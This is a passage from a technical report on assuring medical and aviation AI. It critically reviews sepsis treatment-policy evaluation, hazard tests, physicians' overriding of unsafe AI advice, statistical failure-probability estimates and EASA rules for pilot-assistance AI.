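No test can show whether a sepsis treatment was the right choice in the way that a biopsy can check a radiologist's cancer diagnosis. Each patient receives one sequence of doses, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the influence of treatments on individual outcomes "largely unknowable".

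Doctors' own choices are also a poor standard, because doctors disagree. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked American critical care physicians to treat complex cases on paper. Without advice, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case from the 14 to 16 offered. A system meant to improve on current practice must also sometimes depart from it.

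Researchers therefore use off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that assigns a dose to each state, and off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would do under one policy from the records of patients treated under another. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. If patient i had a total reward of Gᵢ, the estimated value of the policy is

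V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ is the product of one factor for each step of the patient's stay. Given the patient's state at that step, the factor is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it.

This works well for a single decision if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. Over many decisions, the usable sample can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, doctors choose that dose 70% of the time, and a stay involves 20 decisions. If agreement at each decision were independent, only about 8 patients in 10,000 would match the policy throughout, and everyone else would have a weight of zero. But doctors agree with the policy more consistently for some patients than for others, so more patients would remain, though probably those whose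 treatment was straightforward.

Missing information is a worse problem because more records don't solve it. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the database, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 500 of them are very ill. Whatever dose they receive, 40% of the very ill patients and 10% of the others die. Doctors give the high dose to 400 of the very ill and 100 of the others. Among the 500 patients on the low dose, 80 die (16%), compared with 250 of all 1,000 (25%). Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate that always giving the low dose cuts mortality from 25% to 16%, although the dose makes no difference.

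Sivaraman and colleagues show that a good average can hide poor advice. They tested a related model, not the AI Clinician itself, on 6,928 patients whose records it had not learned from. They estimated by weighted importance sampling that its policy was worth 2.97 points more than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, the ones doctors would most want advice about, it was worth 1.43 points less (4.21 less to 1.83 more). This subgroup result could be due to chance, but the difference between these patients and the rest was statistically significant. They also note that it is hard to attribute an outcome to any one decision in a long stay.

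### Four hazards and the doses that cause them

A narrower question, which is easier to test, is how often the system recommends a dose that most specialists would consider dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) tested the AI Clinician this way. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop the system, started from four hazards: too little or too much of each of the two treatments. They worked with clinical experts to turn these into four scenarios that a computer can look for in the records.

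| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Data points with this condition | Clinicians chose unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very low blood pressure (below 55) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | High blood pressure (above 95) | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Very low blood pressure (55 or less) and low central venous pressure (5 or less) | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
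| D | Adequate blood pressure (75 or more), high central venous pressure (15 or more) and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The pressures are in millimetres of mercury. The researchers used central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

In total, the researchers count 21,489 unsafe choices by clinicians among 984,269 data points (2.2%). At the same data points, the AI Clinician would have made 20,079, or 6.6% fewer. It did significantly better in every scenario except C, where the difference could be due to chance. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some data points may fall under two scenarios, but this could also be a slip in the addition.)

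Clinicians are unlikely to have made a dangerous mistake in over half of the cases in scenario A. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill in other respects, so their clinicians may have decided to tolerate it. Some patients were probably at the end of life, despite the researchers' attempt to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. If the clinician had a good reason that the database does not record, the AI's "safe" dose could have been harmful.

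The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat every data point as independent although many come from the same patient. In addition, the hazard test uses patient states that resulted from the clinicians' treatment. If the AI Clinician's advice had guided treatment from the first hour, patients would have reached different states, perhaps including dangerous ones that these records rarely contain.

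### Changing the reward

The researchers then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe choice in the training data. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original AI. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated.

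A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend an unsafe dose but does not forbid it. The model will still recommend the dose if its predicted benefit exceeds the penalty, which may be why so many unsafe choices remained. A simple rule that blocked these doses would eliminate such choices. Unlike the rule, though, the penalty lets the model learn to avoid steps that lead to a dangerous state. A developer can use both.

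The researchers report that the safer version performed almost as well as the original, with an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. They note that the value depends on the reward, and that the penalties alone would lower it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the retrained version would save as many patients. Scoring both versions on survival alone would have been more informative, though it would still have relied on off-policy evaluation. The counts of unsafe choices come from the data used to train the model, so they might differ for another hospital's patients.

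### An earlier constraint on sudden changes

Two years after the AI Clinician's public explanation, a York team tried a similar approach on a different sepsis model. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Clinicians normally adjust norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, gradually because it acts so briefly that a large change in dose can make blood pressure fall or rise sharply within minutes.

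The team checked how many of 2,160 test patients would face at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Policy | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

Off-policy evaluation, which reduces a policy to a single value, could easily have missed that the original model would do this to a third of patients. Jia and colleagues made two changes. They gave the model information about how the dose had changed, and they added a term to the error that training minimises:

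λ max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with any excess, and λ sets how strongly it counts.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified model meets their requirement to be close to clinicians' practice. This is debatable, because sudden changes still affected almost three times as many patients as under the clinicians' policy. The limit for a sudden change also separates dose changes that are nearly the same size. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from zero to the top level is a change of 0.786, which counts as sudden, while going from 0.04 to the top level is a change of 0.746, which does not, although the difference would hardly matter to the patient. Part of the improvement could therefore come from changes that fall just below the limit. Repeating the count with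 a limit of 0.7 would show whether it does.

### Barriers before and after unsafe advice

No training method removes all unsafe advice, so a safety case also has to show what would stop the rest from reaching the patient. Jia and colleagues use bow-tie diagrams for this. The unwanted event, for example "the model recommends a sharp change in dose", is in the middle. Its possible causes, such as a badly chosen reward or unsuitable training data, are on the left, and its possible consequences, such as a heart attack, are on the right. Preventive barriers, such as the penalty in training, are placed between the causes and the event. Recovery barriers, such as a doctor who rejects the advice or a nurse who questions the doctor's order, are placed between the event and its consequences.

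A bow tie diagram can include a number for each barrier's integrity, which usually means the probability that the barrier works when needed. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that unsafe advice gets past all of them is the product of their failure probabilities. A 2022 presentation of the AI Clinician work lists an integrity of 0.881 for the training barrier but no figure for the clinician barrier.

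The published counts do not support a training barrier that works 88% of the time, since retraining removed only 6% of the original AI's unsafe choices. The figure may come from dividing the retrained system's 18,929 unsafe choices by the clinicians' 21,489, which gives 0.881, though the match could be a coincidence. If that is the source, 88% is the share of unsafe choices that remained, and the barrier was far weaker than the diagram suggested.

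The missing value for the clinician matters even more, because the clinician is the main safeguard once the advice appears on the screen.

### Whether physicians stop unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how physicians respond to unsafe treatment advice. The researchers put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe for two of the patients. They then asked whether the physician would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out.

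Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe advice (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe advice. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. In a real hospital, asking would help only if a senior colleague was available and disagreed with the AI. Physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so not all of these requests were reactions to it.

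If 2% of a system's advice were unsafe, then out of 1,000 recommendations, physicians with these rates would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Stopping the safe advice would lose much of the system's benefit if that advice was better than the physician's own plan.

The experiment probably made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the doses were extreme. Physicians were under no time pressure, and they had reason to stay alert because a third of the advice was unsafe. They also had to commit to their own dose before seeing the advice. Jia and colleagues propose the same order for early trials of their model, but would drop the first step once clinicians trust the model. A hospital that dropped this step could no longer rely on the 83% figure.

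The barriers are unlikely to be independent either. In scenario A, clinicians themselves left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases. If the AI recommended the same, many of them would see no reason to object. Safety therefore depends on how often the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, as it does with the reader and the computer prompts in breast screening.

Physicians who stopped the advice may still have been influenced by it. They changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians had planned, which could explain the larger shift. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted unsafe advice when the nurse argued for letting it go ahead.

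Physicians can also improve on poor advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment with 228 physicians, a panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best-rated treatments in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When the advice was poor, many chose a plan close to it on the grid of treatments, and these plans were often good. Still, physicians who saw a recommendation did not do significantly better than those without advice, who chose a best-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Testing the model alone for hazards would not show how physicians prevent harm or draw ideas from imperfect advice.

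### Whether explanations help

Developers often hope that explanations will help users recognise bad advice. The simulated AI gave four explanations at once: how much better it rated its advice than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important measurements, and the past cases that had influenced it most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked.

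Physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

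Every physician saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped them stop unsafe advice. It does give a reason to distrust user surveys. Physicians rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 out of 4), but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues report that such ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour in their earlier work, which includes *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023).

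An explanation can also fail to address the hazard it is meant to guard against. Jia and colleagues list interpretability as a barrier against sudden dose changes, but their evidence is a ranking of the measurements that best predict whether the model recommends any vasopressor at all. They left the size of the dose out of this analysis, so a doctor could not use the ranking to tell whether the dose was about to jump.

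### If rules define safe advice, why use AI?

Nobody knows the best treatment for sepsis, so experts write rules for what counts as unsafe, and researchers judge the AI by those rules. An obvious objection is that if the experts know enough to judge the AI's advice, a hospital could use the rules instead and avoid having to justify a learned component.

People can recognise some bad doses without knowing the best one. Most intensive care doctors would agree that a patient with high blood pressure shouldn't normally receive the highest dose of a drug that raises it. But ruling out the top vasopressor level still leaves 20 of the 25 combinations, and the four scenarios apply to at most 16% of the data points. For the rest, the rules give no guidance, and a model that had learned real patterns from past patients could help.

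This answers the objection, but it also shows that passing a hazard test proves little about the quality of a system's advice. A system that recommended 100 millilitres of fluid an hour and no vasopressor for every patient would make no unsafe choices in any of the four scenarios, while the retrained AI Clinician made 18,929. It would still be unsuitable for a hospital because it ignores each patient's condition. The case for using AI depends on how well it chooses among the doses the test does not count as unsafe, and the main evidence for that is still off-policy evaluation.

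The list of hazards is also incomplete. The researchers mention one that is missing, which is giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. The University of York's project summary, *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, while the published study reports four. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a reviewer should ask, because leaving out a test after seeing its result would make the remaining results look better than they are. Jia and colleagues' analysis also includes causes of hazards that no test on clean records would reveal, such as entering another patient's results.

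Separating the clearly unsafe doses from the rest makes a better test possible. A guard could block the unsafe doses, and a trial could randomly assign physicians to treat patients with or without the AI's advice on the others. Such a trial would be easier to justify where specialists disagree about the best treatment, and it would measure survival directly. Jia and colleagues see their safety analysis as a step to reduce risk before a trial of this kind, which is a reasonable use for hazard tests.

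## What failure probability testing can support

The hazard tests of sepsis advice counted dangerous doses in old records. Many safety cases need the probability that the system's next output in real use will be wrong. A test report does not contain this probability, so an assessor has to combine the test results with assumptions about the demand profile and the right answers, and sometimes with a belief, formed before testing, about how good the system is.

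### Why test accuracy is not enough

A classifier that labels 98% of its test images correctly can have a failure probability in use well above or below 2%. Developers often collect similar numbers of each kind of input so that the model learns the rare kinds too, but then the test images don't follow the demand profile. The test images are also a small sample of those that could occur. A network may label an image correctly but mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice, and the test set usually contains only one of the two versions.

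Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to correct for both problems, building on an earlier version of the model by Zhao, Huang and colleagues. They estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel a random input from the demand profile, in four steps:

1. They divide the range of possible inputs into small cells. They assume that inputs with different right answers are always some minimum distance apart, so a small enough cell has only one right answer.
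2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing a collection of real inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. They estimate the error rate in each cell by generating random inputs there and counting how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. They combine these estimates and their uncertainties.

If Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there, the failure probability is

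λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

If all the estimates are independent, its variance is

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ]).

Suppose a rail inspection aid receives only three kinds of image (real cells would be far smaller). The figures are invented, with standard errors after the ± signs.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rail | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.001 ± 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
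| Wet rail | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.0016 |
| Glare | 0.02 ± 0.005 | 0.300 ± 0.05 | 0.0060 |

The failure probability is 0.0085. Its standard error is 0.0019, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.012. The error rate would have been 0.107 on a test set with equal numbers of the three kinds.

Glare accounts for 2% of the images but 71% of the failure probability and 91% of the variance. Most of that variance comes from not knowing how often glare occurs. The operator would therefore learn more by counting glare images in a season's recordings than by testing the aid on more dry rail. If glare affected 4% of images, and dry rail's share fell by 2 percentage points, the failure probability would rise to 0.0145.

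If no cell occurs more than twice as often as the assessor estimated, this kind of error can make the true failure probability at most twice the estimate. But this limit doesn't cover kinds of input that the assessor thought would never occur. Dong and colleagues point out that data on the demand profile don't need labels, so operators can keep checking the profile with little effort while the system is in use.

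### Results and costs of the cell model

Dong and colleagues tried the method on artificial points in a square, on handwritten digits and on small photographs. For the images, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network less sensitive to small changes.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated failure probability | Seconds per cell |
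|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% | 0.04 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% | 0.43 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% | 0.43 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% | 6.74 |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% | 6.74 |

For the photographs, ordinary training gives about half the test error but three times the estimated failure probability, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy might choose the less reliable network. However, the estimate assumes that every alteration within a cell is equally likely, and real cameras may rarely produce the alterations that make a network fail.

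Checking the square's 62,500 cells one after another takes about 40 minutes. An image has far too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate frequencies from those, and test only cells around existing images. At their speeds, testing 70,000 cells for the digits would take over 8 hours, and testing 25,000 cells for the photographs would take almost two days.

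The low estimates for the square and the digits look too optimistic. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the demand profile. Under that assumption, the test error is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and for the square it is almost four times the model's figure. They interpret this gap as a sign that the classifier is robust, but part of it may come from how they label cells that contain no data. They label each of these cells by majority vote of the classifier's own outputs, so if the classifier gets a whole cell wrong, they count no errors there.

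For the digits, the estimate was above the test error when every cell had equal weight, and far below it when cells were weighted by frequency. Dong and colleagues draw their cells from images that already include more of the common kinds of digit, so weighting by frequency seems to count those kinds twice.

The published upper bound for the square, 0.4899%, also doesn't follow from the formula. A variance of 0.000004 gives a standard error of 0.002 and an upper bound of about 0.88%. The calculation may have used the variance instead of its square root, or the table may list standard errors as variances. Either way, assuming independence makes such bounds very narrow, because independent errors in thousands of cells largely cancel out, but an error that affects all the cells, such as a bad labelling rule, would not.

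Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle, a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, and CORONET, a decision support system that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19 to hospital. The estimate for CORONET agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples, which is a useful check on the sampling. But the method assumes that a small enough cell has one right answer. This may not hold for medical data, because two patients with almost identical records can have different outcomes.

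### The limit of testing alone

The bound for failure-free tests requires about 3/p demands without a failure to support a failure probability of p with 95% confidence, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond. If each of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year were one demand and somebody could check every answer, Penda would need less than a month to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, seven and a half years for 1 in a million, and about 7,500 years for 1 in a billion.

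Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot support such extreme claims for conventional software. The argument applies equally to learned components. Herd, Kelly and Trapp similarly argue in *CUBICS* (2026) that mileage alone cannot show that an autonomous car is safe from rare catastrophes.

More efficient sampling does not remove this limit. Dong and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 2 in 10²² within the cell for one digit image by breaking a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The figure may be right for the random alterations they generated, but the chance that someone mislabelled the image is far greater.

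### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually have some reason to expect a system to work before they test it. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. It starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the test results. But few people could justify a complete distribution. An engineer might justify 90% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands without knowing how to distribute the other 10% over higher failure probabilities.

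Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of a prior belief that the engineer can defend. Of all the complete priors consistent with that partial belief, the engineer finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion and reports that conclusion. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) make this method the core of a safety argument in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*.

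In a simple case, let p be the unknown failure probability and r its highest acceptable value. The assessor believes with confidence θ that p is at most ε, where ε < r. The system then handles n independent demands without failure, an outcome with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The worst prior makes this clean record as weak as possible as evidence for the system. It puts all of θ at p = ε, where a good system is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above r, where an unacceptable system is most likely to have one. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that p is at most r is now at least

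θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ].

Take r = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001. These are the numbers of failure-free demands required:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | For 95% confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 3,564 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |

The classical test needs 2,995 demands for 95% confidence. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs less than a third as many, while one with 50% needs no fewer. Classical confidence has a different meaning, however, since it describes how often a bad system would pass the test rather than how probable it is that this system is good.

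The example also shows why Zhao and colleagues distrust complete priors. Suppose the assessor who is 90% confident that p is at most 0.0001 spreads that 90% evenly from 0 to 0.0001 and the other 10% evenly from 0.0001 to 1. After only 30 failure-free demands, the assessor would be 99.7% confident that p is at most 0.001, whereas the conservative figure is 90.2%. The difference comes entirely from the even spread, which assumes, without evidence, that most bad systems are bad enough to fail within 30 demands.

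Zhao and colleagues list other partial beliefs that an assessor can use, such as an upper limit on the average failure probability, and other conclusions that an assessor can draw, such as the chance of completing a given number of future demands without failure. A failure-free record supports a stronger conclusion when it is long compared with the future period.

The method can be very conservative. If ε equals r, failure-free operation adds no confidence in the worst case, however long it lasts, because a good system and a bad one could both lie at the boundary. A single failure reduces confidence to zero, because the worst-case prior then puts all of θ at p = 0, and a perfect system can't fail. To continue, the assessor would have to defend a further belief, for instance that no classifier for this task fails less than once in a million demands.

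The method also doesn't remove the limit on extreme claims. Even with 90% prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10 billion, supporting a claim of 1 in a billion takes about 830 million failure-free demands, or roughly 2,000 years of demands at Penda.

### Doubts about the prior and the demands

Zhao and colleagues argue that the prior should come from the development record, in response to the objection that an assessor could choose one that gives the desired answer. They divide a classifier's error into three parts. Some error is unavoidable because the right answer varies, for example when two people label the same image differently. Some arises because the chosen type of network can't represent the best rule, and the rest comes from imperfect training. Good development reduces the last two.

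This explains why careful development should help, but not how to derive 90% confidence from a development log. One of the partial beliefs that Zhao and colleagues list is some confidence that the system is perfect. That may be reasonable for a short conventional program, but the unavoidable error makes it unreasonable for a model whose right answers are in dispute.

Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell model could supply the prior. This source is better defined, but if the cell estimates were too optimistic, the prior would be too. The assessor would also have to use different data for the prior and the later test, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Until there is a record of how accurate such priors are, a safety case should show the result for several of them, as in the table above. A reviewer who has only 50% confidence in the developer's process can then see the result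 for that level of confidence.

Another objection is that the published forms of conservative Bayesian inference assume that demands are independent and that the failure probability stays constant. Zhao and colleagues think dependence is likely to have a negligible effect if failures are rare or absent, though they want further study. Their view is hard to accept for a hospital alarm that recalculates its score every 15 minutes, because 2,995 scores could come from a single patient's month in hospital. The better reply is to define a demand more carefully. For video, Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears. A hospital could similarly count each patient's stay as one demand.

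The failure probability stays constant only if the model is frozen and the demand profile is stable. Zhao and colleagues cite extensions that allow either to change, but regard changes in the profile as a major challenge for any argument based on experience in use.

### What target a system that advises needs

Claims of a 1 in a billion failure probability usually concern equipment that acts alone. When a person also checks, the system's own target may be much easier to test. Suppose a hospital will accept that staff and an alarm together miss 1 in 1,000 patients with a dangerous condition. Suppose also that staff miss 5% of these patients without the alarm, and always respond properly to a correct alarm. If their misses were independent of the alarm's, the alarm could miss up to 2% of the patients, and detecting 149 cases in a row would support that. If staff miss half of the patients that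 the alarm misses, the alarm can miss only 0.2%, which would take 1,497 cases in a row to support.

Both numbers are achievable, but which one to choose depends on how often people and the system miss the same cases, as in breast screening. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues say that how to divide a target between two safeguards is an open problem.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* for looser failure probability targets for some warnings. If people have long accepted a small risk without any warning, a warning that often fails to sound may still be an improvement. They add that developers should then also remove faults as far as reasonably practicable, even after meeting the looser target. The argument works only if people keep checking as carefully as they did without the warning.

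### Scope and labels in the calculation

Kläs and colleagues also show how imperfect data and use outside the intended setting change what testing must show. In their example, a car's camera component is allowed to miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence that it stays within this limit. The table shows the highest acceptable upper confidence bound from testing as they add considerations one by one.

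| Consideration added | Highest permitted bound from testing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended setting | 0.15% |
| The component detects at least 30% of its own failures | 0.21% |
| It also detects about half of the use outside the setting | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Kläs and colleagues assume the worst where they have no data. They count every use outside the setting as a failure and assume that every wrong label hides a failure. With 100,000 test images, the first row allows fewer than 149 misses. Accounting for wrong labels alone would reduce this to fewer than 64.

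These assumptions limit how low a failure probability testing can support. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect test result could not support a target of 0.2%. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need labels that are wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, which is a lot to expect where experts disagree. The assumption that every wrong label hides a failure is deliberately pessimistic, and independent experts could relax it by re-examining a sample. Developers can estimate the share of wrong labels from disagreements between people who label the same data, but this doesn't reveal mistakes that all the labellers make.

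Claiming credit for detected failures also needs care in decision support. A car can slow down when it detects that its camera output is doubtful. When a decision support system flags its output to a doctor as uncertain, a failure is harmless only if the doctor then decides correctly.

### Estimates for the current situation

A single failure probability averages over easy and hard cases, but the person receiving the advice has only one case to decide. Several methods therefore estimate reliability while the system is running.

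Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to follow a runway's centreline. Their model repeatedly estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line, using the current camera image, the network's estimates of position and heading, and a check for unusual images. They designed it to assign equal probability to all positions when the observations look unlike the data used to build it. That is a sensible default, but part of the estimate comes from 280 decision trees trained on simulator images, so the model is itself a learned component that needs supporting evidence.

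Kläs and a colleague proposed the uncertainty wrapper in 2019. It leaves the model unchanged and adds an estimate of how likely the current output is to be wrong. It typically groups cases by conditions that affect difficulty, such as rain or darkness, and gives each group a cautious estimate of the failure rate, measured on separate data. A second part estimates whether the case is within the intended setting. Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can quantify how well advanced methods do this, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a setting. They recommend using such methods as a last line of defence without counting them in the calculation. Simple checks, such as whether a car has left the country, are easier to quantify.

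Herd and colleagues take a similar approach in CUBICS, but keep updating the estimates with data from use. A component can run silently while engineers record its successes and failures in each situation. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people in driving images.

| Situation | People present | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
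| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The combined figure does not show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues estimate each rate as (detected + 1) / (present + 2), which moves estimates from small samples towards 50%. They had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, which the network missed, so the estimate is 33% instead of zero. They also report an uncertainty of 2 / (present + 2), which is 0.083 for people in fog and 0.0005 on clear days. An engineer can use the uncertainty to decide where to collect more data.

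The weak point is that a person or another component has to identify the situation correctly. Mistakes in doing so seem able to create false confidence. Under Herd and colleagues' formulas, if 1% of the clear-day cases ended up in the fog group, the fog group's estimated detection rate would double to about 50%, and its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues tested such mistakes by moving clear-day results into the fog group, but concluded that they mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence.

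Each added condition also multiplies the number of combinations, as in the AMLAS example. Many combinations would have no data, so their estimates would depend mainly on the prior. With fewer conditions, failures can cluster in one part of a situation, as when a network misses people in dark clothing at night. In the invented hospital, per-situation estimates would have exposed the alarm's failures only if someone had recorded which patients were receiving extra oxygen.

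## European aviation rules for AI that assists pilots and controllers

Aviation safety rules limit how often an aircraft's hardware may fail. They set no such limit for software, whose developers must instead follow a strict process for finding and correcting errors. This process becomes stricter as the possible consequences become more serious. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects regulators to require both a controlled development process and a target failure probability for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules for AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers, under which the first step is to determine how much authority the person keeps.

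### Levels of authority

EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. The sub-levels in the table come from the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the agency's latest concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
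| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 2B | Acts automatically as a teammate with a shared goal | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
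| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

Decision support systems belong at Level 1. How much evidence a developer needs depends on the consequences of a failure as well as the level. For example, EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a Level 1 tool that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. A tool that warns of another aircraft on a collision course would also be at Level 1, but its failure could kill people.

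In aviation, the development assurance level reflects these consequences, from D for failures with minor effects to A for catastrophic ones. Air traffic systems have a similar scale. Under the latest concept paper, developers must assess safety, security and ethics for every application. How much further work they must do on the model and on how people interact with it depends on both the AI level and the assurance level.

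### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA's guidance and proposed rules on AI are not yet binding. EASA wrote in 2024 that its concept paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", though it can refer to the paper in individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025, it published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

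Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

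The rules set objectives, and an industry standard is meant to help developers meet them. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. However, EUROCAE's annual report, issued in June 2026, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

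### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, illustrates a possible performance target for an assistance tool with an example adapted from earlier research. A camera films the view ahead as an aircraft taxis. A neural network detects no-entry signs, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. Under EASA's definitions, the warning would be Level 1 and the braking Level 2, although both depend on the same network.

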